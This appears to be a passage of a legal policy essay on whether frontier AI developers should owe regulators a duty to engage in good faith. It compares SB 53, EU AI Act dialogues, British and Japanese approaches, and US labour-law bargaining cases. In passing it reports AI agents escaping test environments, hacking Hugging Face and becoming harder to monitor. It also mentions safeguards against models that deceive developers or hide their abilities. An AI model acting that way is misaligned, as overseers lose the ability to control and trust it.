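The first public test of the duty to comply came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind one of the Seoul trackers, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the framework requires for such models. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

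OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

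The critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

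A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 provides no method for interpreting a document that the regulated company wrote. A judge might read an ambiguous passage against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, or might hesitate to penalize the company for breaking an unclear rule. If the judge adopted The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincerity might excuse what it told Nolan about its compliance, but it would not excuse the release.

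OpenAI had to publish a new version of its framework and justify the change within 30 days only if the explanation in its safety report materially changed the framework rather than clarified it. A developer can therefore reduce its duties by describing an amendment as a clarification, and only the attorney general can challenge that description in a suit for the SB 53 penalty.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint is publicly known, so the complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke the law or that a developer can safely rely on a generous reading of its own framework.

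With an engagement duty, the argument would have happened before the release. OpenAI would have had to tell its counterpart how it read the passage, produce the autonomy tests and respond to objections. The counterpart could not have stopped the launch, but it might have persuaded the company to fix the wording or add a safeguard while that was still easy.

### Lawsuits under older California laws

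California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, assured the public of strict controls, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

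The remedies may help explain the choice. SB 53 provides a civil penalty for a developer's failures, while Bonta seeks civil penalties, court orders against OpenAI, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the requested penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but a court might count many violations if it finds that OpenAI misled the public. No court has ruled on the claims.

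The parties also disagree about how OpenAI engaged with the state's investigation. Bonta opened it in September and then served a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had found.

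Bonta and OpenAI both claim to favour engagement but disagree about whether it took place. An engagement duty would give a court a standard for judging this, but the facts would still be hard to establish. A company can hand over thousands of pages and still withhold the useful ones, and it may have legitimate reasons to redact details of a security flaw. The episode suggests that a statute would have to spell out what a developer must disclose, because a general instruction to cooperate would probably lead to the same dispute.

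Advocacy groups have also sued. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two others, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalty, but the Unfair Competition Law lets private parties ask for a court order. Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property, which is hard for a group whose complaint is about danger to everyone. Florida's attorney general has taken a similar route under his own state's law, suing OpenAI and Altman in June over alleged deception in the launch of ChatGPT, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

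All these suits came after the alleged conduct. They depend heavily on what companies told the public, though Bonta's nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise.

### New York, Illinois and California's later laws

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on terms that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For supporters of an engagement duty, the most relevant difference from SB 53 is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers. A permanent office with expert staff could be the body that developers engage with. California's Office of Emergency Services is a less natural choice because it mainly handles disasters.

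Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). It includes the kind of independent check that California's lawmakers removed from SB 53. The requirement is an outcome duty, but auditing can also generate engagement if someone makes the developer respond to the findings. Suppose the auditor reports that staff ignored a threshold in the framework. The company could file the report and do nothing unless the law also required it to correct the fault or give its reasons for leaving it. The next auditor could then check whether those reasons were true.

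California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also concern outside checks. The original 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, with certified developers gaining some protection in lawsuits. The original version of AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. Registration helps address a weakness of the Accord, which lets a company choose an auditor that depends on its goodwill. But registration does little to make developers consider auditors' findings.

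The original idea behind SB 813 is more relevant to the sceptics' complaint that the party a developer must engage with has nothing to bargain with. A developer that lost its certificate would also have lost its legal protection, so it would have had a reason to take the certifying body's objections seriously even without a duty to do so. The risk is that several bodies might compete for developers' business by being easy to satisfy.

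The three lawmakers behind SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 appear to see a gap in their own legislation. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading developers to agree on the pace of AI development. KTVU reports that they wanted the companies to negotiate the terms jointly and let third parties verify them. They called this step urgent because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and said it would not replace legislation. The lawmakers had to ask because SB 53 does not require developers to negotiate with each other or with anyone else. An engagement duty between one company and one regulator would not produce such a pact either, although a regulator talking to every company could at least tell each of them that the others were willing.

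### Congress and preemption

Federal law places no general duty on developers to publish a safety framework or to follow it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a voluntary access scheme, so a company that stays out breaks no law. Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the American AI Security Act and a draft bill from Anthropic. Any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished expires in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

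The new Congress will face pressure both for and against regulating AI. Bonta's office says that a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in September, urging it to act immediately on large AI models. But President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A federal engagement duty therefore looks unlikely soon unless the White House changes its position.

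State AI laws have some protection from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, though he can have federal lawyers challenge it in court. Congress could preempt state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation.

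Developers can reasonably argue for a single national rule. A company that trains one model for the whole country gains little from writing slightly different reports for California, New York and Illinois, and writing them takes its safety staff away from testing. The states can answer that Congress has offered no replacement, so preemption now would mostly return developers to voluntary commitments. They can also point out that Illinois was able to require auditors after California had declined to. If a good-faith engagement duty is worth trying, a state is the most likely place to try it, and broad federal preemption would end the trial before anyone could learn from it.

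A national law could also set a minimum and let states go further. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may already designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow those instead. The act also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence agency might therefore free a company from part of the act by writing a confidentiality term into a contract.

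### The freedom to rewrite

Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as a very low floor. In his summary to Nolan, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, tell the truth about it and change it as needed. The four developers that weakened their pledges to pause made such changes, and SB 53 would not have stopped them, provided they published the new version with a justification. The act doesn't define a good justification, and a sentence about the changing competitive landscape might be enough.

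There is still a good case for letting developers change their frameworks. OpenAI admits that it relies on indirect tests of autonomy, and if the law froze those tests, the company would have to keep running them after researchers had found better ones. A threshold can also prove too strict, for example if a feared ability turns out to give criminals little practical help. A slow approval procedure would delay changes that strengthen a framework as well as those that weaken it. The legislature accepted this reasoning when it made developers review their frameworks every year.

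The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the critics mostly object to weakening and the defenders mostly want to learn. SB 53 treats strengthening and weakening alike. A legislature could instead let developers strengthen a framework at once but require them to give notice and engage with a regulator before weakening it. The law would need an exception for emergencies and a rule for mixed changes, such as replacing a demanding test with a cheaper one that the developer claims is just as good. Developers would often dispute which category a change belonged to.

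A developer could accept a similar restraint under SB 53 as it stands. Every framework covers ten topics, including how the developer will revisit and update it, and the duty to comply covers that part too. If Anthropic or Google wrote that it would consult an outside body for 60 days before weakening any safeguard, California could penalise it for skipping the consultation. The company could later delete the clause, but would first have to consult for 60 days if the clause itself counted as a safeguard.

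## How the European Union, Britain and Japan treat developers' commitments

In the European Union, a developer's main duties come from the AI Act, and its commitments are largely a way of showing that it has met them, whereas under SB 53 the developer's own framework determines most of what it must do. The AI Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, talk to a developer before using its formal powers and make a promise from those talks binding. This is probably the nearest thing in AI law to a good-faith engagement duty, although the developer has no duty to talk.

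### The code of practice

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents. Article 53 requires all of them to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

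Article 56 provides for codes of practice that fill in details the duty to reduce systemic risk leaves open, such as which tests to run. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models in consultation with more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, a signatory writes a safety framework and sends each version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, with a note of what changed and why.

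The AI Office and a board of national representatives had to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and they found it adequate. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission concentrates on checking whether the provider follows it. The Commission expects a provider that does not sign to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. That provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

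A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission's guidance mentions no duty to give reasons first. Leaving the code does not change a company's legal obligations, whereas rewriting a framework under SB 53 does. Articles 53 and 55 still bind the company, so it must find another way to show that it complies.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", in a post that Mondaq quoted. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

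Mistral, which never published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, has signed the code. If one of its models has systemic risk, the code now commits it to give the AI Office a framework, and the act lets the Commission demand documents and fine the company if it doesn't comply. The public might still see only a summary, or nothing.

### A year of presumed good faith

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It announced that during that year it would be lenient with signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code. The AI Office would "consider them to act in good faith" and help them towards full compliance.

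The Commission published two versions of this policy. In one, it said it would not consider such companies to have broken their commitments and would not reproach them for violating the act. In the other, it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken, which left room to find that a signatory that had done nothing for ten months had broken them.

Under this policy, the Commission presumed that a company was acting in good faith, without requiring proof. This was practical, because the code was three weeks old when the duties began and some of its cybersecurity measures take time to build. The policy also gave companies a reason to sign, since the Commission offered those outside the code no comparable assurance. It ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission was to start using fines to enforce full compliance. Models already on the market before August 2025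 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Dialogue, commitments and fines

The Commission has three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, in Articles 91, 92 and 93. Before the Commission uses any of them, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the provider.

| Article | What the Commission may do | What the dialogue beforehand is for |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The article does not specify |
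| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it and its source code, if the information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk | Learning about internal testing, safeguards and procedures |
| 93 | Request steps to comply with certain duties, measures against a serious systemic risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The provider can offer commitments |

Article 93(3) lets the Commission turn a developer's voluntary promise into a legal obligation. Suppose the AI Office fears that a developer's agents could escape from their test environment. During the dialogue, the developer offers to cut the agents off from the internet and let an outside expert check the isolation. The Commission may, by decision, make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer can then no longer drop the measures at will. *How Much Power Does the EU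 AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can offer to change its behaviour to end an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law.

This route is open only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it covers only measures against such a risk at EU level. A promise to protect children from a chatbot would probably not qualify unless the danger was large enough to count as systemic.

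The AI Act also differs from competition law in enforcement. Under competition law, breaking a binding commitment is itself a ground for a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lists four grounds for a fine: infringing the act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, and denying access for an evaluation. It does not explicitly mention broken commitments. The Commission could argue that a broken commitment falls under the first or third ground, and it can reopen proceedings it had closed. Whether a court would uphold a fine for the broken commitment alone is an open question.

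Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has no lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, contrary to Christoph. In setting a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice, but the article does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), treats adherence to the code as a possible mitigating factor. A signatory that promised a test and then skipped it might face a higher fine because it signed.

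The act does not define "structured dialogue". Detailed rules followed in July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, but they mostly concern evaluations and fines. For example, a company accused of a breach gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. The rules set no such procedure for the dialogue, and they do not require either side to send people with authority to decide, share documents beforehand, or give reasons for rejecting a proposal. They mention the dialogue only because an invitation to one restarts the five-year limit for imposing a fine.

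### The first months of enforcement

These articles establish the Commission's powers. Only its practice can show how readily it will use them and against whom, and that practice covers just a few months so far.

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues", which are separate from the structured dialogue in the act. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called them "a first tool of choice" and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them. The formal powers were for cases where talking was not enough.

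The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

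Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office sent these companies a legally binding questionnaire, which is the best evidence so far of what happens to a company that doesn't take part. But they might have received it even if they had attended every meeting, because the act requires the summaries they had not published.

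OpenAI and Anthropic talked to the European Commission first and received formal requests anyway. Both briefed the Commission about their agents' hacking incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said then that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent both requests for information.

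The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). California's attorney general had to go to court over a similar complaint about incomplete answers from OpenAI, whereas the Commission can fine a provider directly for an incomplete or misleading answer, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice.

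Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings soon, though possibly not until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest whether the act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

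No binding commitment under Article 93(3) is publicly known, so nobody can yet tell whether the mechanism produces serious measures or face-saving ones. Christoph warned in May that if the first dialogues ended in vague assurances, providers would conclude that the AI Office had little desire for confrontation. He also described the office as badly short of staff for its task. A small office has a strong incentive to settle, and could accept too little, because agreeing on a commitment takes far less work than an evaluation and a court case.

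In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

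### How close the EU comes to a duty to engage

The structured dialogue has a named counterpart, takes place before the decision, and can end in an agreed solution, but it lacks a duty to engage. Only the AI Office can open the dialogue, and it may choose not to, even if a developer would rather talk than receive a formal request. Articles 91 to 93 do not oblige a provider to accept an invitation, and refusing one is not a ground for a fine. The articles also contain no test of good faith, so a company can attend without offering anything.

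A company that did not engage in the dialogue would be taking a risk. The AI Office can follow a failed dialogue with a formal request, and an incomplete answer to that request can lead to a fine. The company would also lose its chance to settle, because the Commission can make commitments binding under Article 93(3) only if the provider offers them during the dialogue.

The AI Office has bargaining power that the regulator imagined by sceptics of an engagement duty lacks. It can evaluate a model and, with the backing of the rest of the Commission, restrict the model's sale. This supports the sceptics in one respect, since it suggests that a duty to talk adds little where a regulator already has strong powers. A developer facing a possible recall will usually agree to meet even if the law doesn't require it.

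Supporters can answer that the Commission's powers extend only as far as the act, so the AI Office would have little leverage if Google dropped a promise unrelated to its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The timing also differs. A structured dialogue starts when the AI Office has a concern, whereas an engagement duty would start when a developer decided to weaken a promise. A signatory that weakens its framework sends the new version to the AI Office within days of confirming the change, so the office can object or ask whether it still satisfies Article 55 only after the decision has been made. To create an engagement duty, the EU would have to require notice before the change and make the dialogue compulsory.

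### Britain's missing bill

Britain planned to give developers' promises legal force more directly. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing their most advanced models before and after release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do its share of the testing, which was voluntary for developers. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within about a year to make the voluntary agreements binding. He also wanted to make the institute more independent of ministers.

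Parliament has not passed the law the government promised. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and by that summer ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take longer. The institute went on testing models by agreement with the companies. Neither the developers' promises to be tested nor the government's promise to legislate was legally binding.

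Kyle's plan would probably have required developers to give the institute access, which would have created an outcome duty. That would have solved the problem of companies refusing to let testers in. But like Illinois's audit requirement, it would not by itself have obliged companies to respond to the results, so the bill would have needed a separate duty for that.

Britain's delay in legislating suggests that voluntary cooperation can weaken the case for legislation. While developers keep giving the testers access, ministers can put off a difficult bill with few visible consequences, and the weakness of the arrangement becomes obvious only when a company stops. The delay is poor evidence about whether such laws work, because Britain never tried one.

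### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan, unlike the EU, legally requires AI businesses to cooperate with the government, but it has almost no means of enforcing that duty. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly a framework for encouraging research and use. The act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, and it directs the government to write a national plan and guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, offer or use AI must cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the act. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and it can give businesses guidance and advice, but the act contains no penalties.

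A duty without a penalty is less unusual in Japan than it may seem elsewhere. Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), non-binding requests that companies often follow. A company may comply because the same officials handle its licences or subsidies, or because it expects stricter rules if it refuses. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 requires officials to respect that compliance is voluntary and forbids them to treat a company worse for declining. The duty in Article 7 therefore gives officials firmer grounds for asking and makes a refusal awkward to defend in public, but it does not let them punish a company for refusing.

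An early example came in October 2025, after OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that people soon used to make videos of characters from Japanese animation and games. Japan's government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and Masaaki Taira, the digital minister at the time, raised the possibility of using the new act if the company did not respond voluntarily. By then OpenAI had already announced that it would give rights holders more control, and American film studios and talent agencies were objecting too, so the concession cannot confidently be credited to the duty to cooperate.

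Article 7 is too general to serve as a model for an engagement duty. It does not specify which official a developer must deal with, what information the developer must share or whether it must explain a refusal, so a court would have little basis for judging good faith. The article also covers cooperation with the government's measures, not the developer's own promises, so a company could abandon its safety framework without breaching it unless a government measure had called for one. Administrative guidance works best on companies that deal with the same ministry year after year. An American developer that needs no Japanese licence has less to lose by refusing to follow it, although Japan is a large market and the government is a potential customer.

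## What courts count as good faith

Courts in other fields have more experience judging good faith, and the duties they apply are better defined than Japan's duty to cooperate. American judges have been deciding since the 1930s whether employers bargain honestly with unions. Canadian judges decide whether governments have properly consulted Indigenous peoples, and commercial courts sometimes decide whether a company that promised to negotiate actually did. These cases can show how judges distinguish serious engagement from pretense. None of the leading cases involved an AI developer, so they can't show whether such a duty would make AI safer.

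### The American duty to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 made it illegal for an employer to refuse to bargain with the union representing its employees. In 1947 Congress defined bargaining in section 8(d), which requires the employer and union to "meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith" about wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The obligation "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal" or to make a concession.

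Congress added those last words because it distrusted the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *H. K. Porter Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1970), a House committee had complained that the Board was using the good-faith test to decide which concessions employers must make. In 1935 Senator Walsh had described a more modest aim, saying the bill would bring the employees' representatives, with legal authority to negotiate, to the door of the employer's office and no further.

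A case normally starts when a union or employer files a charge. The Board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the Board members rule. A federal appeals court can then enforce their order or refuse to.

Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the classic account of what courts look for in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956). He wrote that good faith takes more than going through the motions and is inconsistent with "a predetermined resolve not to budge from an initial position". But a party can be stubborn, and even seem unreasonable to an outsider, without acting in bad faith. The Board has to infer a party's state of mind from the parties' earlier relations, the events leading up to the talks, and the talks themselves.

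Under the totality-of-conduct test, courts judge good faith by all of a party's conduct. This can help the accused party as well as the accuser. In 1964, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a few hostile acts or remarks can't undo a finding of good faith if the party's conduct as a whole was honest.

### Hard bargaining and surface bargaining

Two disputes, one at a hotel and one at a hospital, show where the line between stubbornness and pretence falls.

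In the NLRB's *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), a union asked a hotel for a new contract with higher wages. The hotel's spokesman rejected all the union's proposals "categorically", talked about the economy for about 45 minutes, and asked for a one-year extension of the old contract. He repeated that request at meeting after meeting. Five months into the talks, the hotel offered a raise of 20 cents an hour, starting the following year.

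The administrative law judge found bad faith, but the Board reversed him. It listed seven kinds of conduct that had counted against parties in earlier cases:

- delaying tactics
- unreasonable demands
- changing terms alone while they are under negotiation
- going behind the union's back
- sending negotiators without enough authority
- withdrawing provisions already agreed
- scheduling meetings arbitrarily

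The Board found none of these at the hotel. It pointed instead to 13 meetings, the late wage offer, an agreement in principle on sick leave and a history of successful bargaining. The Board held that a party may stand firm if it reasonably believes that its position is fair or that it is strong enough to make the other side give in.

George Washington University Hospital lost in the D.C. Circuit's *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), even though it had met the union 30 times in two years. The hospital wanted the right to discipline employees without cause, subcontract their work without restriction and change their benefits at any time. It also wanted employees to give up strikes and accept nonbinding mediation in place of binding arbitration. The union accepted 22 of the 26 subsections in the hospital's draft on management rights. The hospital responded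 by restoring nearly all its original wording, adding only that it would consider "constructive suggestions" at its "sole discretion".

The Board reasoned that this package would have left the employees worse off than no contract, and inferred that the hospital did not want an agreement. The appeals court upheld that finding. In August 2025, the hospital asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NLRB v. District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al* (2025). The NLRB's docket for *Universal Health Services, Inc. and George Washington University* now lists the case as closed.

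The number of meetings a party attends is therefore weak evidence of good faith. The Board can't order concessions, but it can infer a party's intentions from its proposals. An AI developer could attend every meeting and still fail the same test if it offered to keep its auditor only if the regulator gave up its power to request documents. Accepting that offer would leave the regulator weaker than if the developer had promised nothing.

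The analogy is imperfect because American labour law requires both sides to want an agreement, while an engagement duty for developers would not. A developer that preferred to drop its auditor would still satisfy the duty if a good enough reason would have changed its mind.

### Proof of claims, and secrets

In *Truitt*, a union asked for a raise of ten cents an hour. The company replied that anything above two and a half cents would put it out of business, and refused to show any evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could count the refusal as bad faith. The Court reasoned that good-faith bargaining requires "honest claims", and that an argument important enough to make in bargaining needs some proof. The Board had asked only for "reasonable proof", in a form that would not hold up the talks.

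Under the *Truitt* rule, a developer that complained about audit fees would have to show the quotes, but the rule has a large gap. In the hotel case, the NLRB held that the union had no right to have an accountant examine the books, because the spokesman had complained about the economy in general without claiming that the hotel itself was unable to pay. The union had written in its own letter that the hotel "would" not give a raise, and the Board treated the difference between "would not" and "could not" as critical.

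A well-advised developer could use the same gap by saying only that it no longer considers the audit worthwhile, which makes no factual claim that anyone could ask it to prove. A statute for AI should therefore require the developer to give its reasons and supporting documents from the start. American labour law already does something like this for basic facts. A union has a presumptive right to information such as the wage rates of the employees it represents, but must show a specific need for data on profits. A legislature could similarly make safety test results available automatically, but require the regulator to show why it needs a developer's budget.

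Developers will often have good reasons to keep information secret. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a power company had rejected ten employees for a technical job because of their scores on an aptitude test. Their union challenged the rejections and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the scores with names attached. The company objected that the test would be useless once candidates could prepare for it, and that it had promised confidentiality to those who took it.

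The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company, rejecting the idea that a union's interest in relevant information must always outweigh all others. The Board had ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, with restrictions on their use, but the Court doubted that a judge could punish the union for breaking those restrictions. It also let the company withhold named scores until the employees concerned consented. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit as *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, that court refused to enforce direct delivery of the tests.

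The company won partly because it had disclosed so much else. It had given the union its validation studies, an outside consultant's report, sample questions and the scores without names. It had offered to show the full test to a psychologist the union chose. The Court saw no evidence that the company had invented its concern for confidentiality to obstruct the union.

Developers have much the same problem with their own tests. An evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities loses value if the questions leak into training data, and some of the questions could help a criminal. *Detroit Edison* suggests a workable compromise, in which the developer shows the regulator the method and results, lets a vetted expert inspect the rest, and removes trade secrets that have no bearing on the decision. If a developer rejected every such arrangement, its concern about secrecy would look much less sincere.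 The right compromise also depends on who receives the information. Public officials may face penalties for leaking it, but an informal group of employees may not, so a developer would have better grounds for withholding information from the group.

### Changing terms during the talks

Courts infer bad faith in most cases where they find it, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz* (1962) created a rule that requires no such inference. While negotiating with a union, a steel company changed its sick-leave plan without consulting the union, gave discretionary raises to 20 of about 50 employees, and introduced automatic raises more generous than those it had just offered the union. The Court held that an employer breaches the duty to bargain by changing conditions of employment that are under negotiation, even if it honestly wants a contract, because the change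 defeats the purpose of the talks much as a flat refusal to negotiate would.

According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer may change employment terms once the parties reach agreement or an overall impasse. It may act earlier if the union is preventing either outcome, if an economic emergency requires prompt action, or if the change concerns a recurring event, such as an annual pay review, and the union has had notice and a chance to bargain. Under *Katz*, even after an impasse an employer can't grant raises greater than any it has offered the union.

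These rules would transfer well to AI. A developer could not delete a safeguard before meeting the regulator to discuss it. If the talks reached a real impasse, the developer could go ahead, but only with a change it had already proposed. For example, a developer that had discussed narrowing its audit could not then abolish it. The emergency exception could cover a flaw that makes an existing safeguard dangerous.

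The part of *Katz* about generous changes is harder to apply to AI developers. The Court worried that unrequested benefits waste concessions that could have been traded in bargaining and divide the union's members. A regulator that wants safer models has neither problem when a developer strengthens its framework without asking.

Developers have revised their frameworks at their own discretion for years, and they are likely to defend another revision as a continuation of that practice. The NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023) reports a decision rejecting a similar argument for discretionary changes during negotiations for a first contract. The Board has reversed itself on past practice before, so a legislature would do better to settle the point in the statute.

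### What a court can order

American labour law is much better at identifying bad faith than at remedying it. In *H. K. Porter*, a union wanted the company to deduct union dues from wages. The company already made deductions for insurance and charities, and it deducted union dues at some other plants. It refused at this plant because it was "not going to aid and comfort the union". The Board found that the company was trying to prevent any agreement, and eventually ordered it to grant the union a dues-deduction clause.

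The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in 1970, holding that the Board may require a company to negotiate but may not impose a contract term, even on a company that has repeatedly bargained in bad faith. By then the dispute had lasted more than eight years, mainly, the Court said, because the company was skilled at using every opportunity for delay. Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Potter Stewart. He would have let the Board impose the clause in the rare case where a party refused it solely to avoid an agreement.

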